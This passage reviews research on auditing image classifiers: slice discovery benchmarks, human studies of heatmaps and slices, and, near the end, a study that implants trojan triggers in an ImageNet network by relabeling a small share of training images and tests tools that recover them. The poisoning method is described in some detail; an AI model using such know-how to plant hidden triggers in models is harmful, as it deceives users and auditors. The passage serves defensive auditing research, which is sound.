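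The fall may have several causes. Models trained on photographs probably have natural faults that compete with the planted ones, and the team could not tune the methods for each COCO model. The recall rule may also have contributed. A model counted as having a blind spot if it recognised the target at least 20 percentage points less often inside it than outside. If a model recognises 90% of other animals but 70% of zebras, a method that returned exactly the zebras the model missed would cover only 30% of the blind spot and fail the recall rule. This problem hardly arises with the drawings, because models trained on them fail on almost every image in a blind spot.

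Spotlight beat Domino on drawings but fell far behind it on COCO. Domino normally uses CLIP, whose training images resemble photographs more than coloured squares. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own activations instead, its discovery rate on drawings rose from 0.64 to 0.80, matching Spotlight's. CLIP therefore explains most of Domino's poor result on drawings, but not why Spotlight did so badly on COCO.

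Other tests suggest that the type of image is only part of the explanation. Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of birds, where each blind spot was a single kind of bird, and lowered the recall threshold further, to 0.3. PlaneSpot scored 0.61, Domino 0.57, Spotlight 0.56 and Barlow 0.39. *CB-SLICE* compared methods on four datasets with two known slices each. For ordinary networks, Domino's precision-at-10 ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, and Spotlight's from 0 to 0.25. Spotlight scored lowest on images of handwritten digits, which are not photographs of everyday scenes either.

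Spotlight's score of 0.79 on drawings could therefore have badly misled an engineer choosing a tool. PlaneSpot's first place is more consistent, but its lead over Domino on COCO is modest relative to the standard error of 0.05 on each score.

### More faults and narrower ones

On drawings, all four methods had lower discovery rates and higher false discovery rates for models with more blind spots. The discovery rate is the share of a model's blind spots that a method finds, so the drop means that each blind spot was, on average, harder to find in models with more of them.

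The effect was harder to isolate on COCO because the more blind spots Plumb and colleagues tried to plant in a model, the less often the model learned the narrow ones. Narrow blind spots made up 54% of those learned when the team tried to plant one per model, 47% with two and 40% with three. Models with three blind spots therefore had an easier mix. To separate the effect of number from that of breadth, the team trained 82 more models with only broad blind spots, varying how many each had, and 70 with a single blind spot that was either broad or narrow. Discovery rates generally fell as the number of blind spots rose, and all methods did worse on narrow ones.

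These tests also show that the best method depends on the model's blind spots. Domino had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot on COCO models with one broad blind spot, while PlaneSpot did better when there were several. An engineer would need to know how many blind spots her model has to choose between the two methods.

A method that finds one of three blind spots can leave its user worse off than a discovery rate of 1/3 suggests. Plumb and colleagues cite research in which techniques for fixing a single blind spot often made the model worse on others. They also criticise earlier benchmarks, including Domino's, for planting only one blind spot per model. This is not quite accurate, because many settings in Domino's benchmark have several planted slices. However, Yu and colleagues found that the models did not do badly on all of those slices.

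Narrower blind spots are defined by more features, so they contain fewer images. If one of the features is the presence of a square, a blind spot defined by five features contains about 1 in 16 of the drawings with squares, and one defined by seven contains about 1 in 64. A method then has fewer mistakes to group. On drawings, the discovery rates of all the methods except Spotlight (Barlow, Domino and PlaneSpot) fell as the blind spots became narrower.

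All methods were also less likely to find a blind spot if its definition included relative position, meaning whether the square lay above or below the middle of the image. This weakness matters for finding shortcuts, because the network that distinguished stars from moons by their place in the image relied on this type of feature. Results for Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's own activations, depended less on the type of feature than results for the two methods that use another network.

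### Two blind spots in one slice

Plumb and colleagues examined the blind spots that each method had missed on drawings and sorted their images into four groups: those the method did not return, those it placed in a slice that belonged to one blind spot, those it placed in a slice that merged several blind spots, and those it placed in a slice with too many images from outside any blind spot.

| Method | Not returned | In a matching slice | In a merged slice | In a diluted slice |
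|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Domino | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Spotlight | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Merging accounted for at least a third of the images for every method, and for more than half with PlaneSpot. In Spotlight's failures, almost half of the images were in a slice that matched the blind spot but didn't cover enough of it.

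Suppose a model fails on small orange circles next to a square and on striped text next to a square, with 50 images of each. If a method puts all 100 images into one slice, the model is wrong about every image in it, but the precision for each blind spot is only 0.5, so both count as missed. An engineer might still notice two kinds of image in the slice, or she might see only the square they share and learn nothing. The discovery rate is the same in either case. With the lower threshold on COCO, the same rule can give too much credit, because a merged slice may count as a discovery of the larger blind spot.

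The team also checked whether the blind spots were too similar to separate. They looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map for the ten models in which merging was most common, and in eight of them the blind spots were easy to tell apart by eye. In those eight, the clustering step had failed to use information that the map contained. The benchmark's design may also contribute to the merging. Each blind spot must fit the rules that keep the list unambiguous, so later ones in a model tend to resemble earlier ones, while natural faults need not resemble each other.

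An engineer could look at the map herself instead of relying on clusters. Plumb and colleagues tried this with a standard image classifier and photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. Earlier research had suggested that the model relied on hands holding the fish, but on the map its mistakes seemed to be confined to tench underwater. In new photographs collected from the web, the model recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. The underwater description fits these results better than the earlier one, although it rests on five mistakes.

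### Settings tuned on known blind spots

Before the comparison, Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 other models with known blind spots, and the settings greatly affected the discovery rate. PlaneSpot's rate was 0.57 when it ignored the model's confidence while clustering, and 0.95 when it gave confidence a small weight. Spotlight's rate was 0.49 with a minimum slice size of 0.005, 0.88 at 0.01 and 0.02, and 0.48 at 0.04. Across the settings tried, Domino's rate ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, and Barlow's from 0.07 to 0.48.

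In a real audit, an engineer can't compare settings this way, because she would need to know the blind spots to calculate a discovery rate. If she picked 0.005 for Spotlight, she couldn't tell from the output that 0.01 finds far more blind spots. The rates on drawings were therefore measured with settings that suited the test.

Alternatively, a method's settings can be chosen without a list of known slices. *CB-SLICE* chooses its number of slices by checking when adding more stops improving the fit of its clustering. On a dataset of handwritten digits, this happened at about five to ten slices, the same range in which the scores against the known slices levelled off. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one setting of one method on one dataset.

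As with text classifiers, the engineer could also tune the method on faults she plants herself, but those faults would have to resemble the ones she is looking for. Spotlight's two best settings had the same average but differed markedly in how well they found broad and narrow blind spots. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a single setting may not be enough to find every blind spot in a model. She could run a method several times with different settings, but she would then have more slices to inspect.

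### Wrong labels and discarded models

The planted blind spots are unusually severe because milder mislabeling often failed to create any. It is unclear whether natural faults behave similarly. The drawings also come with correct test labels. If an annotator had mislabeled the same group throughout a real dataset, the engineer's test labels would probably contain the same errors. The model's predictions would then match the labels, and these methods would have no mistakes to group.

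Plumb and colleagues discarded the 25 of 90 COCO models that had not learned every planted blind spot. The number they kept ranged from 19 of 30 for the furniture task to 25 of 30 for the animal task. Models failed to learn narrow blind spots more often than broad ones, so testing on the remaining models favours methods that are good at finding broad blind spots.

A model that passed the check may still not have the fault the team intended. For example, it might fail only on zebras in tall grass, but often enough to lower its result for all zebras by 20 percentage points. A method that returned every zebra in tall grass would have found the actual fault, but the benchmark would count this as a miss if those images made up less than half of all zebras.

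## What people conclude from explanations and slices

SpotCheck's scores come from a program that compares sets of images, so they don't show whether a person looking at a slice would recognise the fault. People also have to interpret heatmaps and rankings. Several experiments have tested what people conclude from these tools. In the earlier ones, participants judged which part of an image a model used, or whether a model was fit for sale. In a later one, participants described a model's faults in their own words.

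### The caption or the picture

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, describes networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word written at the bottom. For one network, the word always named the object, so the network could identify the object from the caption alone. For the others, random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do much worse.

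The planted caption only partly worked as a shortcut. For cabs, all the networks used the picture more than the caption, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption and others on the picture.

Fifty crowdworkers then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random words. Each worker saw only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two heatmap methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, they looked at four photographs with their heatmaps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a 10-point scale. They also rated their confidence.

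The ratings favoured the right answer 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Fifty workers did six tasks each, and over 300 judgements guessing would usually produce a result between 44% and 56%. But the workers did not seem to be guessing. For cabs in the network trained with correct captions, they rated the caption as more important, although the network mainly used the picture. A printed word may stand out in a heatmap because of its sharp edges, as the hospital tag did in normal models.

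Whenever one heatmap method led the workers to the right answer, the other did not. An engineer who trusted only findings that both methods supported would have had no correct ones. Her own confidence wouldn't have helped either, because the workers were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

This task was much easier than discovery because the workers knew both candidates and only had to compare them. Kim and colleagues contrast the result with TCAV, whose scores closely matched the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions. The experiment shows that people misread heatmaps, but since no worker saw a TCAV score, it doesn't show that they would have done better with TCAV.

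### Quality testers for a dog-breed classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine they were quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The team recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. For each model, participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and a heatmap for each photograph. They then rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

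The planted cue was the background. The team trained one model on photographs in which each of the ten dog breeds always appeared in front of its own scene, such as a canyon for beagles, snow for Great Pyrenees and a waterfall for Saint Bernards. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the predictions gave little reason for suspicion. The question participants answered did not mention backgrounds.

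| Heatmap method | Normal model, median | Normal model, mean | Reliant model, median | Reliant model, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the reliant model well below the normal one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps, but slightly above it when they saw integrated gradients. For every method, a majority said the reliant model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. So even with integrated gradients, most participants noticed something odd, but they did not rate the model lower for it.

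The same people firmly rejected three other faulty models. One had learned from random labels, one had lost the weights of its top layer, and one had to classify breeds that were not in its training data. All three made obviously wrong predictions, and participants mostly cited these predictions, not the heatmaps, as their reason. A model that relies on a shortcut does not make such obvious errors as long as the cue is present. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves. It is unclear what they would do with images they could not judge, such as hand X-rays.

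No group in the study saw the reliant model without heatmaps, so the low ratings with SmoothGrad may be partly due to the photographs. A dog cut out and placed in front of a waterfall can look strange even without a heatmap.

The planted backgrounds also made the fault unusually easy to see. Each breed had its own background, so every heatmap of the model that relied on them could show the problem. A hospital tag that marks only one of five age groups would affect far fewer of the heatmaps an engineer looks at.

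### With and without a warning

The blinded study of 2022 added a group that saw no explanations, cues that marked only one class, and two more kinds of tool. In the 2020 paper, a first test of ranking training points by influence had looked promising. For images with a planted background, 91% of the most influential training images also had one. But nobody had tested whether such a ranking would change a person's mind about a model.

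Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned one about possible shortcuts, but not the other, the blind group. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They saw its predictions either alone or with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images.

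The table shows the median ratings. An asterisk marks the results that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| What participants saw | Normal model, blind | Normal model, warned | Reliant model, blind | Reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

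Blind participants who saw only predictions gave the reliant model a median rating of 4, meaning they would probably recommend it. Each type of explanation lowered that median to 3. Among warned participants, only those who used TCAV had a median as low as 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led blind participants to conclusively reject the reliant model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so, a finding they limit to visible cues.

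### Why a lower rating is not a rejection

The explanations measurably increased blind participants' uncertainty. An engineer who gives a model a 3, the middle of the scale, neither approves nor stops it, and a hospital in a hurry may use the model anyway.

A low rating is also weak evidence of a shortcut if the method lowers the ratings of sound models too. Blind participants who saw influential training images were more cautious about both the model that relied on the shortcut and the normal one than the group that saw only predictions. They gave both models a median rating of 3, so by this measure the method didn't help them tell the two apart.

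SmoothGrad and TCAV did better in this respect. Blind participants who saw either one rated the normal model 4 and the reliant model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations therefore seem to have given people some information about a cue nobody had mentioned. This is easy to miss in the paper's summary, which describes the methods as ineffective.

The warning may have made TCAV users more suspicious of every model rather than better at recognising the faulty one. It lowered their median rating from 4 to 3 for the normal model and from 3 to 2 for the reliant one, so the gap between the models was one point with or without the warning. With SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither median. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether the warning improved recognition, and the paper's statistical tests compare the explanation methods within each condition,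 not the size of the gap with and without a warning.

The blind group may not have been fully blind to the shortcut when using TCAV. TCAV scores each concept separately, so it can show the shortcut directly only if the tag is one of the listed concepts, and in that case users can see from the list what to look for.

It isn't clear what rating counts as rejecting a model, because two papers that use the same scale apparently set different thresholds. In 2020, participants gave the model with planted backgrounds a median rating of 2 with SmoothGrad, and Adebayo and colleagues wrote that participants did not convincingly reject it. In the 2022 paper, a median of 2 with TCAV counted as a rejection.

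Finally, the median rating can be the same whether many people find the shortcut or none do. Suppose 25 people rate a reliant model. Twelve notice the tag and rate the model 1, and the other 13 notice nothing and rate it 3. The median is 3, the same as if all 25 had noticed nothing. But 48% of people would have stopped the model in the first case, and none would have in the second. For an engineer who wants to know how likely she is to find a shortcut, that share matters more than the median.

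### Descriptions checked on further photographs

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked people what was wrong with a model that detected objects in COCO photographs, then checked whether they were right. The team studied errors that the model made after ordinary training and planted none.

The team chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each returned four slices of photographs in which the model often missed it. As a baseline, the team also made four slices per object from randomly chosen misses. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each examined 12 of the resulting 60 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. Three students described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

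Before seeing any slices, each student saw 40 random photographs of the object and the model's overall accuracy. For each slice, the student saw its top 20 photographs, with the model's misses outlined in red, and described one group of images on which the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The student then selected the photographs that matched the description and rated how hard the description was to write.

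To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find photographs of the object that resembled it, looked through the 80 most similar ones and kept up to 40 that really matched. They calculated

gap = accuracy on typical photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that match the description

and counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The typical photographs were the 100 that CLIP rated most similar to a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".

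The researchers found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the rest. Of the 136, 70 were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 35% for random misses, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random misses was statistically significant.

Even that result is less certain than it looks. The test treats every description as independent, but three students described each slice and each student described 12 slices. The study used only 20 slices per method, all from one model.

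The published percentages and totals fit 18 correct descriptions out of 51 for random misses, 20 of 41 for PlaneSpot and 32 of 44 for Domino, although the paper's appendix lists slightly different group sizes. If we also count the excluded descriptions, which weren't checked, as failures, the shares fall to 30%, 33% and 53%. These are lower limits, because some of the excluded descriptions may be right. But an engineer who can't find enough matching photographs can't confirm her suspicion either, so the lower figures may be more realistic for her.

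The 35% baseline is surprisingly high, given that the pictures had nothing in common except the object and the model's failure to find it. Some groups are probably hard for any model, and a student can guess them without a tool. Domino's benefit is therefore the 38-point difference between its 73% and the baseline.

Domino also did better than PlaneSpot here, though not significantly, whereas PlaneSpot did better in SpotCheck's COCO tests. Johnson and Plumb helped develop PlaneSpot, so a preference for their own method is unlikely to explain the result. SpotCheck scores a method on whether it covers most of a planted group, while Johnson and colleagues score it on whether a person can draw a correct conclusion from the 20 photographs it shows.

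### How the check affects the score

The share of descriptions counted as correct depends heavily on which photographs the team uses as a baseline. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of typical photographs but in 58% of all photographs of broccoli. Suppose it recognises broccoli in 60% of the photographs that match a student's description. That is 28 points below the rate for typical photographs, so the description counts as correct against that baseline. It is also 2 points above the rate for all photographs, so the same description counts as wrong if the team uses those instead.

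Johnson and colleagues repeated the check in two other ways. First, they used all photographs of the object for comparison. Second, they also changed the search to rank photographs by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name alone.

| Check | Random misses | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against typical photographs | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Against all photographs | 20% | 41% | 53% |
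| Against all photographs, with the changed search | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order of the methods stays the same, and Domino always has a significant lead over random misses, but its share of correct descriptions could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. In a small trial with five descriptions, 75% of the photographs returned by the changed search really matched, against 48% for the original search. But the model recognised the object in 30% of the matching photographs from the changed search, compared with 47% for the original. The team therefore suspects that the changed search makes a group look harder than it is.

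All three checks may be somewhat lenient. The team searched the collection of photographs that the slices came from, and they describe no step for removing photographs the student had already seen. Most of those were misses, so including them would make a description look more accurate than it is. This would affect the random misses as well as the two tools.

### Coherent slices and wrong descriptions

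Earlier researchers often judged slices by their coherence, meaning how many of the images fit a common description. Both tools clearly beat random misses by this measure. Students found that an average of 12.9 of the 20 images in a Domino slice fit their description, and 12.8 in a PlaneSpot slice, compared with 8.8 for random misses. They also found the tools' slices easier to describe.

But within the tools' slices, coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. The rank correlation between coherence and correctness was 0.06, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two tools. The sample of about 85 descriptions is large enough to rule out a strong association but not a weak one.

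This is probably because the tools look for errors. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of giraffes behind fences, and the model recognises 83 of them, the same share as for giraffes in general. A slice discovery method collects the 17 misses and adds three photographs that the model got right. All 20 show a giraffe behind a fence, so the slice is coherent, and the model's accuracy on it is 15%. A student shown this slice would naturally but wrongly conclude that fences cause the errors, because the slice leaves out the other 80 photographs of giraffes behind fences, all of which the model recognised.

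Johnson and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it directly. It fits the comparison between the two tools. Their slices were equally coherent and about equally easy to describe, but the students' conclusions were correct 73% of the time with one tool and 49% with the other. How easily students could describe a slice was a poor guide to whether they were right, as was the crowdworkers' confidence in their reading of heatmaps.

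The remedy is to look at more images that match the description, including ones the model gets right. Several students asked for this, and one wanted to retrieve other images while writing the description to see how good it was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also search for examples that contradict the user's idea, since people tend to look for confirmation.

### Three readers, different conclusions

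The three students who saw the same slice often described it differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

These figures come from a generous rule. Two annotators compared every pair of descriptions for the same slice, and a pair counted as equivalent if either annotator thought so. By this rule, 48 of the 120 pairs were equivalent, but the annotators disagreed about 22 of them. If both had to agree, only 26 pairs would count. Full agreement on a slice requires all three of its pairs to be equivalent, so under the stricter rule at most eight of the 40 slices (20%) could have it.

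Different descriptions of the same slice can both be correct. The annotators' instructions treat "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different, because a child can sit next to broccoli without eating it. If the model does badly on both groups, both descriptions are correct. Some slices may also contain more than one fault. In a pilot study that didn't limit what people could write, users often combined two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes next to a striped animal. The team then told participants to describe only one group per slice.

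The pilot suggests that people can sometimes see that a slice has two themes, so SpotCheck's rule for merged slices may underestimate what people would learn from such a slice. In the main study, the students had to choose one theme, which probably added to the disagreement.

The disagreement means that the outcome of an audit depends on who looks at the slices. An engineer working alone may settle on one of several plausible descriptions without thinking of the others. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from the variety by discussing several candidates and testing each. They report results per description, not per slice, so their results don't show how often at least one of three readers was right about a slice.

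### A verdict and a description

The blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues leaves a different gap from the slice study. They knew which cue they had planted, so they could have counted how many participants found it, but their published results consist of ratings. A participant may give a low rating because of a vague unease, or because she dislikes the heatmap's colours. A rating of 2 is far more useful to an engineer when the participant has identified the tag, because only then can the engineer learn what to fix.

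Johnson and colleagues know what their participants thought was wrong and whether they were right. But the errors occurred naturally rather than being planted, so the study has no recovery rate. Domino's 73% is the share of reports that were correct, and that share could be 100% even if every student described the same weakness and missed nine others.

The slice study also lacks a sound model for comparison. The students had to name a fault for every slice, including the random misses. The blinded study includes sound models and shows that warnings and some explanations can make people doubt these too.

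The results also do not show that slices work better than heatmaps. The studies used different models, participants and questions, and a natural weakness may be easier to describe than a shortcut. "Broccoli on pizza" describes something visible in the photographs. If a model relies on a hospital tag, the X-rays it gets wrong may share only the absence of a tag, and a reader would have to compare them with correctly classified X-rays to notice this. The 40 random photographs that students saw before each set of slices would help with such a comparison, but the study did not test whether people can make it.

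A reader's knowledge of the subject could matter even more. All the participants in these experiments could recognise a dog, a cab or a giraffe, and had some idea of where a heatmap should point. An engineer looking at hand X-rays may not know where it should point. A radiologist would have firmer expectations and might notice sooner that a model is ignoring the bones, but the experiments did not include radiologists.

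Researchers could combine the two designs by giving participants both reliant and normal models without saying which is which, asking them to describe any fault they find, and checking whether the description names the planted cue. This would give a recovery rate and a false alarm rate for people using each tool. In tests with implanted triggers, crowdworkers try to identify the trigger from a tool's output, which comes closer to this design.

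## Finding implanted triggers in ImageNet classifiers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a link that someone has implanted in a model between a feature of the input, called the trigger, and a wrong output. A network with a trojan might classify ordinary photographs correctly but label any photograph containing a smiley emoji "bullfrog". Security researchers study trojans as a form of attack. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to test tools, and surveyed 1,000 people to see whether they could recognise the triggers in images the tools produced.

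Trojans resemble planted shortcuts, except that a trigger comes with a wrong label in the training data, while the hospital tag came with the correct one. Triggers are also rare. If an auditor's test images don't contain the trigger, the model's accuracy looks normal, heatmaps have no trigger to mark, and slice discovery methods have no trigger-caused mistakes to group. Casper and colleagues chose trojans for this reason, arguing that much of the value of discovery tools is in showing how a model will behave on inputs its users don't have. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023), which introduced a contest on the same trojans, calls the test only a "basic sanity check", since not all real faults are likely to resemble trojans.

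### Twelve trojans in one network

The network was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Casper and colleagues altered a small part of the training data and trained the network on it for two more passes. They implanted four trojans of each of three types:

- **Patches:** the team pasted a small picture, such as a clownfish or a green star, at a random place in 1 of every 3,000 images and changed the label.
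- **Styles:** they redrew a whole image in the texture of, for example, jellybeans or wood grain, again in 1 of every 3,000 images.
- **Natural objects:** they looked for photographs that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, and changed only the label, in about 1 of every 1,500 images.

When the team added the triggers to test images, the patches produced the intended wrong answer in 92 to 98% of cases, the styles in 82 to 100%, and the natural objects in only 31 to 43%. On ordinary images, the network's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

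Half of the patches and styles worked on any image. Each of the others worked on only one class, so a green star made the network label a wallet, but no other object, as an orangutan. To teach the network this restriction, the team also added the star to images of other classes and left their labels unchanged.

The argument about missing data doesn't quite fit the natural objects, because forks do appear in ordinary photographs. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the relabeled fork images were in the training set, about 33 validation images contain a fork, and the network would classify about ten of them as cicadas. An engineer who looked through all the images misclassified as cicadas might notice the forks without any special tool.

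### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods under favourable conditions. Each method received images that already contained a patch trigger, as if the engineer had found them by luck. They used 100 images and two networks, the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patches.

They scored each heatmap by its Pearson correlation with a second map, which had the value 1 at every pixel of the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The correlation is 1 if the heatmap marks the whole trigger evenly and nothing else, and close to 0 if the marked pixels are unrelated to the trigger's location.

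Suppose the trigger is 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A heatmap that marks the trigger and another area of the same size scores 0.67. A heatmap that marks only a two-pixel outline of the trigger scores 0.34, although a person might find the outline easier to interpret. A low score therefore doesn't always mean a user would miss the trigger.

For comparison, the team used an edge detector, which marks places where the brightness of an image changes sharply. It doesn't use the network, so its map of an image is the same whether or not the network has a trojan. Most of the 16 methods struggled to beat it. Five, including LIME and the plain gradient, did better on average, but "not by much", according to Casper and colleagues. An engineer could have got nearly the same map without using her model, which fits the earlier finding that hospital tags stand out in the heatmaps of normal models.

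Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This method covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the network's output changes. Casper and colleagues caution that it is known to have trouble with very small or large features and with sets of features.

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) applied seven attribution methods to 36 networks with trojans. They drew a box around the area that each heatmap highlighted and measured how much it overlapped with a box around the trigger. Six of the seven methods failed to highlight the trigger completely. They also replaced the pixels in the highlighted box with those of the original image and checked whether this restored the network's correct answer. In a VGG-16 network with 60-pixel triggers at random positions, it did so for 9% of images with occlusion and 91% with Guided Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. The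 best attribution method seems to depend on the network, the trigger and the scoring rule.

### Building an image from the network's responses

Feature synthesis can look for a trigger without using an image that contains it. The simplest version starts with random pixels and a target class, such as bullfrog. It calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the network's score for bullfrog, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. If a smiley emoji strongly raises the score, something like a smiley may appear in the image.

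Without further restrictions, the result can look like noise to a person and still raise the score. The methods differ mainly in how they steer the process towards recognisable images:

- **Feature visualization** builds an image that strongly activates one neuron. This can be the output neuron for the target class or one of ten inner neurons that contribute most to it. The method builds the image either from wave patterns (the Fourier version) or with a small network that draws it (the CPPN version).
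- **Adversarial patches** are small pictures that the method optimises while pasting them at random places in ordinary photographs, so they have to work against many backgrounds.
- **TABOR** also searches for a trigger that works on ordinary photographs, and penalises large ones. Its developers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels.
- **Generator methods** optimise a patch indirectly, through a network that has learned to produce realistic images. One version perturbs the generator's internal activations to make a single patch. The other retrains the generator so that it can produce many.
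- **SNAFUE** starts with patches from a generator and looks for natural photographs that produce similar activations in the network under test. It then pastes the closest matches into other images and keeps those that best change the answer.

Casper and colleagues introduced SNAFUE and the retrained generator, and took the other seven methods from earlier work. SNAFUE reintroduces some dependence on data, because it can only return images from its collection of about 265,000. When the team added the four patch triggers to that collection, SNAFUE's top ten images included the right trigger for only two of the four.

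All these methods also require the user to specify which class to investigate. The team supplied the target class for every trojan and, for methods that paste a patch into other images, the source class if there was one. An engineer wouldn't have this information. To find a trigger like the green star, which makes the classifier mistake only wallets for orangutans, she might have to try all 999,000 ordered pairs of classes.

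### Nine methods and a thousand readers

For each trojan, each method produced 100 images, and the team kept the ten that best met the method's goal. Crowdworkers saw these ten and chose which of eight options the images resembled. The options were pictures for patch and style triggers and words for natural objects. The wrong options were moderately hard to rule out, with colours or meanings similar to the trigger's.

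A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together. Each person answered one question per trojan, plus one with an obvious answer as an attention check. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The columns for each type are averages of the results that Casper and colleagues published for its four trojans.

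| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Class neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Perturbed generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
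| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The natural objects affected the network least, but people recognised them most often with the two generator methods and SNAFUE. A generator trained on photographs may be better at producing a sandwich than a green star. The answer options may also have helped, because a person who sees something like bread can match it to the word "sandwich" without comparing it with a particular picture.

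The styles show the opposite pattern. The network learned them about as firmly as the patches, but the nine methods averaged 14%, barely better than guessing.

The averages also hide large differences between individual trojans. With the perturbed generator, 98% of people recognised the fork, compared with 1% with the retrained generator. The retrained generator was better for the strawberry, at 69% against 10%. An engineer who used only one of these closely related methods could miss a trigger that the other made obvious, and she would have no way of knowing which to use.

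Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the crowdworkers with CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the method. CLIP did worst on the three methods that helped people most, so its scores would have been a poor basis for choosing a tool.

### What the 49% refers to

In this benchmark's best-known result, people who saw the images from all nine methods at once identified 49% of the triggers on average. The best single method, the perturbed generator, reached 47%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

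*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) later attributed the 49% to the "best method" tested, although it took nine tools to get that result. An engineer who read this description might expect the same result from one tool.

The figure also covers triggers that people recognised at very different rates. With all nine methods together, more than half of the group chose the right answer for three patches (the smiley, the clownfish and the star) and three natural objects (the fork, the apple and the sandwich). At most 12% did for any of the four styles. If a trojan counts as found when most people choose the right option, the recovery rate is 6 out of 12.

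Combining methods helped less than it could have. If an engineer knew the best method for each trojan, the average would be 72%. This is an optimistic limit because it takes the highest of nine results after the fact. But it suggests that people who saw all the images often saw a helpful set and didn't know to trust it over the others.

### A new record and four secret triggers

The network contained four more trojans that the 2023 paper didn't describe. From September 2023 to March 2024, a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, offered prizes for beating the 49% and for finding the secret triggers.

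To try to beat the record, entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 original trojans, and the organisers surveyed 100 people as before. A team led by Jieun Yun won and set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists FEUD, a method by Hayden Moore and colleagues, in second place. The recognition rates later published for FEUD average 45%, which is below the old record, so only the winning entry beat it.

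The 2023 paper had already named the 12 triggers, so entrants could adjust their methods until the images looked right. The four secret trojans were a better test of discovery because entrants had no list of options. They could use any method and had one guess for each trojan. The table shows their guesses, with each trojan's target class in brackets.

| Entrant | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
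|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
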